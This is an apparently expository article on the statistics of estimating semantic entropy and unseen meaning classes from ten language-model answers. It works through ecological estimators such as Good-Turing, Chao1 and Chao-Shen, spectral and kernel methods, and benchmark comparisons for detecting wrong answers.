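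Hausser and Strimmer developed the method to analyze gene activity. In one application, they had nine measurements for each pair of genes and a table of 256 possible combinations. They knew the table's size because they had chosen the categories.

For semantic entropy, the user has to guess K, and the estimate depends heavily on that guess. If the user counts only the six observed classes, the running sample gives λ = 1 and an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. With K = 10, λ is 0.60 and the estimate is 2.21. With K = 50, λ falls to 0.38, but the estimate rises to 3.00 because 44 unseen classes share some of the probability. If all ten answers differ, λ is always 1 and the estimate is ln K, so it depends only on the user's guess.

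Hausser and Strimmer report that the method seems robust to overestimating K, based on a test with 1,000 classes, half of which could never occur. In the running sample, though, doubling K from 10 to 20 raises the estimate by 0.39 nats, more than the entire Miller-Madow correction. McCabe and Huang found the method less reliable in under-sampled simulations than in well-sampled ones.

### Why no formula can remove the bias completely

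No estimator is unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size. Paninski gives a short proof. Let T be any rule that turns n answers into a number. Its average is the sum, over every possible sequence of answers, of the rule's value for that sequence times the sequence's probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{(x_1,\dots,x_n)} T(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;p_{x_1}p_{x_2}\cdots p_{x_n}$$

The answers are independent, so each sequence's probability is a product of n class probabilities. The sum is therefore a polynomial of degree at most n in those probabilities.

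Entropy is not a polynomial. For two meanings with probabilities p and 1 − p, its slope is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, while the slope of a polynomial stays finite. The two functions cannot agree for every p, so every rule is biased for at least some distributions.

An estimator can still have a very small bias if its polynomial follows the entropy curve closely. But Paninski found that the polynomials that fit best have large coefficients of alternating sign, so a small change in the sample causes a large change in the estimate. Paninski's final estimator limits bias and variance together, but it requires the user to specify the number of classes.

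### The collision probability

Some other measures of variety do not have this problem. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers have the same meaning:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^{\,2}$$

It is 1 when the model always means the same thing and 1/K when K meanings are equally likely. Because it is a polynomial of degree two, two answers are enough for an unbiased estimate. With more answers, the estimate is the fraction of pairs that agree:

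$$\hat C = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The running sample has 45 pairs of answers. Six pairs fall within the class of four and one within the class of two, so the estimate is 7/45, or 0.156. Summing the squares of the observed fractions would give 0.24. That method overestimates on average because it also compares each answer with itself.

Rare meanings cause little trouble when estimating the collision probability, because squaring their probabilities makes them almost irrelevant. A meaning with probability 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the collision probability, compared with 0.046 to the entropy. For the same reason, the collision probability is not a substitute for entropy when rare meanings matter. An estimate from ten answers is also far from precise. If there are ten equally likely meanings, the true value is 0.1 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.045.

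The entropy H is never less than −ln C, where C is the collision probability. Strong and colleagues, who credit this bound to the physicist Shang-keng Ma, used it to check their extrapolation. When the plug-in entropy fell below the bound, they knew their sample was too small.

The check is much less useful with ten answers. The running sample gives −ln 0.156, or 1.86, which is above the plug-in estimate and so suggests under-sampling. But ten answers split evenly between two meanings give 0.81, although the entropy of two meanings cannot exceed 0.69. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate introduces an upward bias. The estimated bound is infinite when no two answers agree, which happens in 38% of samples of ten from fifty equally likely meanings.

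### How many samples are enough

The plug-in estimate needs many more samples than classes to be reliable for every distribution, but more elaborate estimators need fewer. Valiant and Valiant (2015), in *Estimating the Unseen*, prove that on the order of K/log K samples are enough to accurately estimate the entropy of any distribution with at most K classes, and that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, reached the same limit using polynomials that approximate the entropy curve.

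The gain over the plug-in estimate is modest. K/ln K is about 72,000 for a million classes, 12.8 for fifty, and 4.3 for ten.

The theorem describes how the required sample grows as K becomes large, but it leaves the constant factor open. It therefore does not show that ten answers are enough for ten meanings, or only slightly too few for fifty. The accuracy a user wants might require thirty or a hundred answers instead of ten. McCabe and Huang set the constant to 1 for the related problem of estimating the number of classes, and obtained a limit of 35 classes for ten samples. This limit is a convenient marker of where estimation becomes risky, but it does not guarantee accuracy below 35.

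The limit also describes the worst case. *Data Amplification* (2019) points out that real distributions are often simple and may need far fewer than K/log K samples, for example when a small fraction of the possible outcomes has most of the probability. A model that nearly always gives one of two answers is an easy case, even if it could occasionally produce hundreds of others. Ten answers can therefore be enough for one question and far too few for another, and a user cannot determine from the theorem which case applies.

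Applying it would also require a value for K, and open-ended questions may have no clear upper limit on the number of possible meanings. Paninski cites a result by Antos and Kontoyiannis that if the number of classes can be infinite, then for any estimator and any rate, the error shrinks more slowly than that rate for some distribution with finite entropy.

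## Estimating unseen categories with methods from ecology

Ecologists rarely have a list of the species in a forest, so they have to estimate how many their samples miss. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. Fisher used counts like these to estimate that he would find about 75. Later methods in ecology also rely mostly on the species that appear only once or twice in a sample.

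An ecologist may want to know how many species the traps missed, or what share of the animals belong to those species, and the two answers can be very different. If a forest has 300 species of beetle, including 200 rare species that together make up 1% of the beetles, traps that catch only the other 100 species miss two-thirds of the species but only 1% of the beetles.

With a language model, meaning classes take the place of species. The number of unseen classes is the semantic alphabet size minus the number seen, and their total probability is the missing mass. The missing mass is easier to estimate because it depends little on very rare meanings, which no small sample could reveal. A thousand extra meanings with negligible total probability would greatly increase the alphabet size but hardly change the missing mass.

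### Leaving one answer out

The missing mass is the chance that the next answer will have a meaning not yet seen. I. J. Good published the standard way to estimate it in 1953, developing an idea from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. The method treats each answer in the sample as if it were the next one.

Set aside one of the ten answers and check whether its meaning appears among the other nine. If the answer is a singleton, its meaning does not appear there, so it would have been new. Any other answer would have repeated a known meaning. Doing this for all ten answers gives the Good-Turing estimate, the fraction that would have been new:

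$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The running sample has four singletons among ten answers, so the estimated missing mass is 0.4. By this estimate, the next answer has a 40% chance of being a year the model has not yet given.

Each answer set aside is compared with only nine others, so the estimate really describes a sample of nine. Its average is the expected missing mass after n − 1 answers, which is slightly more than the expected missing mass after n:

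$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

For ten equally likely meanings and ten answers, the expected Good-Turing estimate is 0.387 and the expected probability of the unseen meanings is 0.349. In their review of earlier results in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) note that this difference is at most 1/n for any distribution, where n is the number of answers.

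*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the argument to data without sharp boundaries between classes, where points have only distances between them. The extension counts the sampled points that are farther than a chosen radius from every other sampled point.

### Coverage and the share of classes seen

Coverage is one minus the missing mass, or 0.6 in the running sample. *On species richness and rarefaction* also gives a refined estimate that uses the number of classes seen twice:

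$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}$$

This corrects for the difference between nine answers and ten, and raises the estimated coverage of the running sample to 0.62.

Some authors use the word "coverage" for the share of classes seen, k divided by the alphabet size. McCabe and colleagues define it this way, while Arora and colleagues define it as the probability held by the seen classes. The two quantities are equal when all classes are equally likely, because k out of S such classes hold k/S of the probability. In that case, dividing the number of classes seen by the estimated coverage gives an estimate of the alphabet size:

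$$\hat S = \frac{k}{1-f_1/n}$$

For the running sample, this is 6/0.6, or 10.

The formula can fail badly when the classes are not equally likely. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and splits the other 10% evenly among 20 rare answers. In 39% of ten-answer samples, the common answer appears nine times and one rare answer appears once. Such a sample contains only 2 of the 21 classes, but they hold 90.5% of the probability. Good-Turing estimates the coverage at 0.9, which is nearly correct, but the estimated alphabet size is 2/0.9, or about 2.2. Since common classes are more likely to appear in a sample, the observed classes usually make up a larger share of the probability than of the alphabet, and the estimated alphabet size is then too small.

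### Chao's lower bound

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published an estimate of the number of classes that does not assume equal probabilities. Ecologists seldom used it until 1994, when Robert Colwell and Jonathan Coddington applied it to species and named it Chao1. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive the closely related version for repeated surveys, and the same algebra works for counts of individuals. Writing f₀ for the number of unseen classes, the expected counts are

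$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n,\quad \mathbb{E}[f_1]=n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\quad \mathbb{E}[f_2]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the product of the first and third sums is at least the square of the middle one. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]\;\ge\;\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]}$$

The two sides are equal when all classes are equally likely. Otherwise the right side is smaller, so it is a lower bound on the expected number of unseen classes. A sample with many singletons and few pairs implies many unseen classes, because a sample containing nearly every class would contain most of them repeatedly.

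To use the bound, one replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. Ecologists often drop the factor (n − 1)/n, which leaves two common forms:

$$\hat S_{1}=k+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}, \qquad \hat S_{2}=k+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

The second, bias-corrected form also works when no class appears exactly twice. The choice hardly matters for Corbet's butterflies, where the first form adds 94 unseen species and the second adds 92. For the running sample, the first gives 14 classes in total and the second gives 9. Keeping the factor (n − 1)/n changes these to 13.2 and 8.7.

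The estimate also depends heavily on how the entailment model groups the answers. If it wrongly merged two of the years that appear once in the running sample, the class sizes would be 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the first formula would give 6 instead of 14. If it put the two answers of 1908 in separate classes, there would be six singletons and no pairs. The first formula would be undefined and the second would give 22.

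The inequality holds for expected counts, so an estimate from one sample can exceed the true number of classes. For example, if the running sample came from a model with ten equally likely meanings, the first form would be too high by four.

### Correcting the entropy for coverage

Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published an entropy estimate in 2003 that needs the missing mass but not the number of classes. It first multiplies each observed frequency by the estimated coverage, Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n. *An improved estimator of Shannon entropy with applications to systems with memory* (2022) explains that this step is needed because observed frequencies always add up to one, while the true probabilities of the seen classes usually add up to less. In the running sample, the frequencies 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06.

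The next step makes up for the classes that are absent. If a class has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The method divides each class's contribution to the entropy by this chance. A class with a 50% chance of appearing then counts double when it does appear and zero when it does not, so its average contribution is correct. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson method. It would give an unbiased entropy if the true probabilities were known, but here the formula has to use the shrunken frequencies:

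$$\hat H_{CS}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\,\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

The calculation for the running sample is as follows.

| Class size | Shrunken frequency p | −p ln p | Chance of being seen | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.343 | 0.94 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.254 | 0.72 | 0.353 |
| 1 (each of four) | 0.06 | 0.169 | 0.46 | 0.366 |

The total is 2.18 nats, compared with a plug-in value of 1.61. Most of the increase comes from the singletons, each of which has a weight above 2 to account for similar classes that did not appear. The result is not the entropy of any particular distribution. Strimmer notes in *entropy.ChaoShen*, the documentation for an R implementation, that the method has no underlying list of class probabilities.

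Vu, Yu and Kass (2007) soon brought the method to neuroscience in *Coverage-adjusted entropy estimation*, which was motivated by data on neural coding. McCabe and colleagues cite their work as showing that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true entropy as the sample grows.

### Entropy as a sum of missing masses

Chao, Yun Tao Wang and Lou Jost found a more direct link between entropy and missing mass in 2013. The logarithm can be written as an infinite series, −ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …. Multiplying by p and adding over all classes gives

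$$H=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{M_m}{m}, \qquad M_m=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^m$$

Here M_m is the expected missing mass after m answers. The entropy is therefore high when new meanings keep appearing as the sample grows.

A sample of n answers is enough for unbiased estimates of the first n − 1 terms, and their sum is exactly the digamma estimate described earlier. That estimate is too low because it leaves out all the later terms. The Chao-Wang-Jost estimate adds them by extrapolation. It starts from the Good-Turing value f₁/n and assumes that each further answer multiplies the missing mass by the same factor:

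$$\hat H_{CWJ}=\hat H_\psi+\sum_{m=n}^{\infty}\frac1m\cdot\frac{f_1}{n}\,q^{\,m-n+1}, \qquad q=\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1+2f_2}$$

When f₂ is zero, the formula for q uses f₁ − 1 in place of f₁ and 1 in place of f₂.

In the running sample, q is 36/38, or 0.947. The estimated missing mass falls from 0.4 after nine answers to 0.379 after ten, 0.359 after eleven, and so on. The later terms add up to 0.35, which raises the digamma estimate from 1.90 to 2.25 nats.

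The missing mass falls by a constant factor with each new sample only if all classes are equally likely. Otherwise it falls by a smaller proportion each time, because the more common unseen classes tend to appear first. The extrapolation can therefore miss much of the entropy in a long tail of rare meanings.

### Too many singletons, or none

All these estimates depend on a few small counts, so some samples give strange results. The next table shows them for five possible samples of ten answers, using the bias-corrected form of Chao1. Entropies are in nats.

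| Class sizes | Missing mass | k/(1 − f₁/n) | Chao1 | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Chao-Wang-Jost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 9 | 1.61 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 9, 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten singletons | 1 | undefined | 55 | 2.30 | undefined | 4.20 |

The first two samples have the same plug-in entropy, but their ecological estimates differ because the first sample suggests many unseen meanings and the second suggests none.

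If all ten answers differ in meaning, the estimated coverage is zero. The alphabet estimate then divides by zero, and every term of the Chao-Shen formula becomes (0 × ln 0) / 0, which is undefined. This is common when the model is very uncertain, and it happens in 38% of ten-answer samples from fifty equally likely meanings. A common workaround is to count one singleton fewer, which sets the coverage to 0.1 and gives a Chao-Shen entropy of 4.82 nats, the entropy of about 124 equally likely meanings. This value depends on an arbitrary choice about how to avoid dividing by zero. McCabe and colleagues instead switch to a hybrid alphabet estimate that uses the similarity between answers.

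If there are no singletons, the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated number of classes equals the number already seen. The Chao-Shen formula no longer shrinks the frequencies, but it still divides each class's term by the chance of that class being seen, so ten samples split evenly among five classes give an entropy of 1.80 instead of the plug-in estimate of 1.61.

Ten identical answers give zero entropy under every method in the table. A model that gives its most likely answer 80% of the time produces such a sample in 11% of cases, and the missing mass is then 0.2. No method that uses only the class sizes can distinguish this model, from that sample, from one that always gives the same answer.

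The sample with sizes 9 and 1 can cause the overestimate described earlier. If the second answer has a true probability of 1%, the Chao-Shen estimate is more than nine times the true entropy.

### How accurate Good-Turing is with ten answers

The strongest mathematical guarantees for Good-Turing need far more than ten answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a bound that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ,

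$$\left|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\right|\le\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The first term allows for the bias, and the second for chance variation in both the estimate and the missing mass itself.

With ten answers and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the estimate's error is 1.70. The missing mass and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and this bound is uninformative. It falls below 1 only at 28 answers, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 2,600. Kalai and colleagues apply the idea to a model's training data, where samples are far larger. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

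The bound is loose because it has to cover the worst distributions and unlucky samples. The mean squared error gives a better idea of the typical error. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that its worst-case value is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With ten answers, that is a root-mean-squared error of about 0.25. They also prove that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n, which is a root-mean-squared error of about 0.16 with ten answers.

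*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the estimator's error can reach its maximum once there are about 1.17 times as many classes as samples. For ten answers, that is about twelve meanings, so questions with around twelve possible meanings are among the hardest for the estimate.

An error of 0.25 is large, but the plug-in estimate effectively assumes the missing mass is zero, which can produce a much larger error. Exact calculations for samples of ten give the following values.

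| Model | Average missing mass | Average Good-Turing estimate | Typical error of Good-Turing | Typical error of assuming zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer 99% of the time, another 1% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 equally likely meanings | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 equally likely meanings | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50 equally likely meanings | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

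"Typical error" means the root-mean-squared error. Good-Turing is slightly worse than assuming zero when there are almost no unseen meanings, and much better when there are many. Over a mixed set of questions, the large improvements can outweigh the small losses.

The Good-Turing estimate helps by distinguishing very uncertain models or questions from nearly certain ones. Across repeated samples of the same question, it can rise when the true missing mass falls. If a model has ten equally likely meanings and a sample of ten answers happens to include all of them, every meaning is a singleton, so Good-Turing estimates the missing mass as 1 when it is actually 0. When meanings are equally likely, a sample with more singletons than usual has generally found more of the meanings, which leaves less missing mass.

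Small missing masses are also hard to estimate in relative terms. With ten answers, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1, so it cannot distinguish a missing mass of 0.01 from one of 0.04. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass may not approach one even as the sample grows, unless the distribution meets certain conditions.

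### Whether the entropy estimates improve

In the simulations by McCabe and Huang described earlier, the ecological corrections made entropy estimates more accurate. With 20 to 50 equally likely classes, Chao-Shen reduced the plug-in estimator's error from 1.39 nats to 0.73, and Chao-Wang-Jost reduced it to 0.56. With 2 to 10 classes, both reduced it only from 0.33 to about 0.25.

However, the ecological methods did not clearly outperform Grassberger's estimator, which comes from physics. Its error for 20 to 50 equally likely classes was 0.66, between those of the two ecological methods. For the steep Zipf distribution, its error was 0.56, compared with 0.57 for Chao-Shen and 0.60 for Chao-Wang-Jost. Chao-Shen also had one of the highest variances in under-sampled cases.

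The ecological methods did better on real species. McCabe and Huang treated 58 collections of tropical insects as complete populations, drew samples of 10 to 50 insects from each, and ranked the methods by accuracy. Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost ranked just behind their own new method, which estimates the missing mass differently.

The true entropy of a language model's answers is unknown, so McCabe and colleagues compared each ten-answer estimate with a substitute, the entropy of 100 answers weighted by token probabilities. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and Chao-Shen had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations. It reduced that error by 11% to 23% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by 36% to 46% on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, where the plug-in errors were largest for most models. With Chao-Shen, the root-mean-squared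 error on BioASQ was still about one nat for every model.

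## Estimating how many meanings a model could give

The ecological formulas use only the sizes of the meaning classes. The entailment model that sorts the answers also gives a probability, for each pair, that one answer implies the other, but the grouping step reduces this to a yes or a no. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, McCabe and colleagues combine the class sizes with these probabilities to estimate the semantic alphabet size, then use that estimate to correct the entropy.

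### Counting meanings without sharp boundaries

The method's use of entailment probabilities comes from *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023). The paper gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" differ in meaning, but not completely, and a yes-or-no grouping cannot express this. Entailment judgements can also be inconsistent. A classifier may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C, and the groups then depend on the order of the answers.

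Lin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network. Let a_ij be the probability, according to the entailment model, that answer i implies answer j. The link between two answers has strength w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji)/2. Let W be the matrix of these strengths and D the diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total strength. The normalised graph Laplacian L and the resulting count are

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{EigV}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_i)$$

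where λ₁ to λ_n are the eigenvalues of L.

The sum works as a count because, by a standard theorem, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Each zero adds 1 to the sum. If all links within each group have full strength, the remaining eigenvalues equal 1 and add nothing, so the sum is exactly the number of groups.

Suppose ten answers form two blocks of five. Any two answers in the same block have a link of strength 1, and any two in different blocks have a link of strength c. The eigenvalues are then 0, 2c/(1 + c) and eight 1s, so

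$$U_{EigV} = 1+\frac{1-c}{1+c}=\frac{2}{1+c}$$

With no links between the blocks, the count is 2. It falls to 1.82 at c = 0.1 and 1.33 at c = 0.5, and reaches 1 when the two blocks mean the same thing. Weak links within a block raise the count. If c is 0 but different answers in the same block have links of only 0.8, the count is 2.38.

In one of the paper's examples, a model gave ten answers to a question about the band Pink Floyd. The answers had between two and three meanings, and the spectral count was slightly above 2. Ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier varied more, and their count was almost 6.

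Lin and colleagues also tried linking any two answers that did not contradict each other, which worked less well. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave ten mostly useless answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these contradict each other, so this version of the count was low, while the version based on entailment was high.

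To test the scores, they drew 20 answers per question, rejected the most uncertain questions first, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, this average was 85.0% with the spectral count, 78.8% with the observed number of classes and 79.2% with semantic entropy weighted by sequence probability. Rejecting questions at random gave 61.2%, and a perfect ordering would have given 87.0%. The spectral count did better than the observed number of classes in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

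However, the spectral count only measures variety among the sampled answers. Each eigenvalue adds at most 1 to the count, so ten answers can never give a count above 10, even if the model could give many more meanings. It must therefore be combined with another method to account for unseen meanings.

### Taking the larger of two estimates

The Good-Turing alphabet size, kn/(n − f₁), does allow for unseen meanings, but it is undefined when every answer is a singleton and adds nothing when none is. The spectral count has its own flaw: it can be lower than the number of classes already seen. McCabe and colleagues therefore take the larger of the two estimates where both exist:

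$$\hat S_{hybrid}=\begin{cases}U_{EigV} & \text{if } f_1=n\\[2pt] \max\!\left(\dfrac{kn}{n-f_1},\,U_{EigV}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then put k/Ŝ_hybrid into the Chao-Shen entropy formula in place of the Good-Turing coverage.

In the running sample, different years do not imply one another, so the spectral count is about 6. The Good-Turing size is 10, which makes the hybrid size 10. The coverage is then 6/10, the same as the Good-Turing coverage, and the hybrid entropy is 2.18 nats, the same as the Chao-Shen entropy. This happens whenever the Good-Turing size is larger than the spectral count, because converting coverage into a size and back returns the same coverage. The hybrid entropy can differ from Chao-Shen only when the spectral count is larger or when every answer is a singleton.

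The spectral count can exceed one even when all ten answers fall into one class. Every count-only estimator described so far gives such a sample an entropy of zero. But if the links between the answers have a strength of 0.8, the spectral count is 1.22 and the hybrid entropy is 0.16 nats. At a strength of 0.6, they are 1.56 and 0.29 nats. The hybrid method can therefore rank questions that would otherwise tie at zero.

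The hybrid size can drop sharply when a sample becomes more varied. If two of ten answers share a meaning and the other eight all differ, the Good-Turing size is 9 × 10/2, or 45. If all ten differ, the method switches to the spectral count, which cannot exceed 10. A model with fifty equally likely meanings produces the first kind of sample 42% of the time and the second kind 38% of the time, so its estimated size would often be 45 for one sample and 10 or less for the next.

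The hybrid entropy changes much less, from 3.81 to about 3.5 nats. In the all-different case, it also barely depends on the links. A spectral count of 10 gives 3.54 nats, 8 gives 3.53 and 5 gives 3.61.

When classes are not equally likely, a better estimate of the number of meanings can also make the method's entropy estimate worse. The method uses the share of classes seen, k/S, as the coverage, but the Chao-Shen formula needs the total probability of those classes. The earlier model, which gives one answer 90% of the time and splits the rest among 20 rare ones, has a true entropy of 0.62 nats. For a sample with class sizes 9 and 1, Chao-Shen gives 0.53. The hybrid formula with the correct alphabet size of 21 would give 0.84, because it would treat the two observed classes as having only 2/21 of the probability when they have 90.5%.

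### How much more accurate the entropy becomes

McCabe and colleagues tested the hybrid entropy on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters: Phi-3.5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared estimates from ten answers with the weighted entropy of 100 answers, as they had for Chao-Shen.

Three of the four datasets were HotpotQA, BioASQ and SQuAD 2.0, which consists of questions written about Wikipedia passages. The fourth, POTATO, was new and has 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, which has 722. The number of acceptable answers to a question was a weak predictor of how many different answers a model gave. The semantic alphabet size depends on the model, and a list of correct answers is a poor substitute for estimating it.

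The hybrid entropy had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on BioASQ, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. On HotpotQA, it fell by a little over a third for most models, compared with 11% to 23% for Chao-Shen. The extra improvement must come from samples in which the spectral count was the larger estimate or all the answers differed, since the two methods are otherwise identical.

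A mean squared error of 0.73 still corresponds to a typical error of 0.85 nats, which is more than the entropy of a choice between two equally likely meanings.

The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so on average it falls below the true entropy, though by much less than an estimate from ten answers does. With fifty equally likely meanings, the plug-in estimate from 100 unweighted answers averages 3.63 nats, which is 0.28 below the true value. The estimate from ten answers averages 2.18 nats, so a test against the reference would measure a shortfall of 1.45 when the real one is 1.73. Such a test understates the plug-in estimate's error on very uncertain questions, and it penalises a correction that comes closer to the true entropy than the reference does.

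McCabe and colleagues show that each further group of ten answers adds less information about the distribution, and that the gain becomes small well before 100. This suggests that 100 answers are an adequate reference for most questions. But there could still be many meanings that are each too rare to appear in 100 answers.

The comparison also misses grouping errors, because the same entailment model groups both the ten answers and the hundred. If the model wrongly separates two wordings of the same answer, both entropies can be too high, and the measured error may still be small. On POTATO, the model's groupings agreed with a human annotator's on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings and 89% when they all meant the same thing.

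In the three earlier cases, a rare meaning appeared early and caused an overestimate. These cases distorted one of the paper's graphs, which shows the average ratio of each estimate to the reference. The reference for one question was below 0.005 nats, and with a reference that small, even a modest absolute error produces a very large ratio. Leaving out that question restored the usual pattern, in which the hybrid entropy was too low on average but less so than the plug-in estimate. The mean squared error is less sensitive to such cases because it does not divide by the reference.

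### Sequence probabilities do not remove the bias

When token probabilities are available, a user could weight the classes by sequence probability instead of correcting the counts. McCabe and colleagues found that the weighted entropy had nearly the same bias as the plug-in estimate and stayed close to it at each sample size from 5 to 100.

The two methods assigned almost the same probabilities to the classes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them was nearly always below 0.01, and the largest average for any model and dataset was 0.018, for Llama-3.1 on BioASQ. Since the weighted formula also assigns no probability to unseen meanings, better weights for the observed classes cannot correct for the missing ones.

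The weights did help in the three overshooting cases, where the weighted entropy stayed close to the reference.

### Which scores find wrong answers

McCabe and colleagues also tested how well eleven scores detected wrong answers, using ten answers per question. One was the method from *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which takes into account how closely the answers are related. Standard semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

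It also begins with a network of answers and their links, but uses the ordinary Laplacian, L = D − W. It then computes

$$K=e^{-tL}, \qquad \text{KLE}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\ln\mu_i$$

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of K after rescaling so that they add up to one. The matrix K is a heat kernel. It describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links after time t. Heat spreads quickly among closely linked answers, which concentrates the eigenvalues and lowers the entropy.

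McCabe and colleagues used a t of 0.3 and counted each direction of a link as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral relation and 0 for contradiction. With these values, two answers have a kernel language entropy of 0.54 nats if they entail each other, 0.65 if they are neutral and 0.69 if they contradict each other. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the other two.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly, but the kernels they used in practice do not. Kernel language entropy is therefore a separate measure of variety, not an estimate of the entropy of the meaning classes.

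AUROC values differ more between models and datasets than between scores, so McCabe and colleagues compared the scores in pairs. For each combination of model and dataset, they simulated 100 matches between every two scores, allowing for the statistical uncertainty in each AUROC. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which rates each score by which others it beat, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score's rank.

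| Score | Rank among eleven |
|---|---|
| Spectral count (U_EigV) | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid alphabet size | 1 to 4 |
| Entropy over wordings | 3 to 4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4 to 5 |
| Pairwise-similarity score of Nguyen and colleagues | 6 |
| Plug-in entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Weighted semantic entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Chao-Shen entropy | 7 to 11 |
| Good-Turing alphabet size | 7 to 11 |
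| Observed number of classes | 7 to 11 |

The hybrid entropy was more accurate than the plug-in estimate and ranked above it in detection. Chao-Shen also made the entropy more accurate in every combination, but its detection rank was indistinguishable from the plug-in estimate's. The Good-Turing size did no better than the observed count.

The spectral count seems to explain most of the hybrid methods' advantage in detection. Without it, the hybrid size would be the Good-Turing size, and the hybrid entropy would be the Chao-Shen entropy. The spectral count alone ranked at least as high as either hybrid, although it does not account for unseen meanings. In a later test by McCabe and Huang, with five models and six datasets, the spectral count also ranked first and the hybrid entropy second.

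Entropy over wordings ranked above weighted semantic entropy, which is surprising because the wording-based measure did much worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 *Nature* study. The newer test used different models, questions and methods of marking answers, so it is unclear which of these caused the reversal.

Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, and a score can win most of its matches by a small margin. The 100 simulated matches for each pair of scores reuse the same AUROC estimates, so the ranks may be more uncertain on new models or datasets than these intervals indicate.

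### Combining the two signals gradually

The hybrid size uses whichever estimate is larger and ignores the other. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, blend the two instead. Their method, SHADE (Soft-Hybrid Alphabet Dynamic Estimator), replaces the Good-Turing missing mass with a version that also uses the number of classes seen twice:

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{2.08}{n^{0.7}}\right)+\frac{4.1}{n^{1.7}}\,f_2, \qquad \hat C=1-\hat M$$

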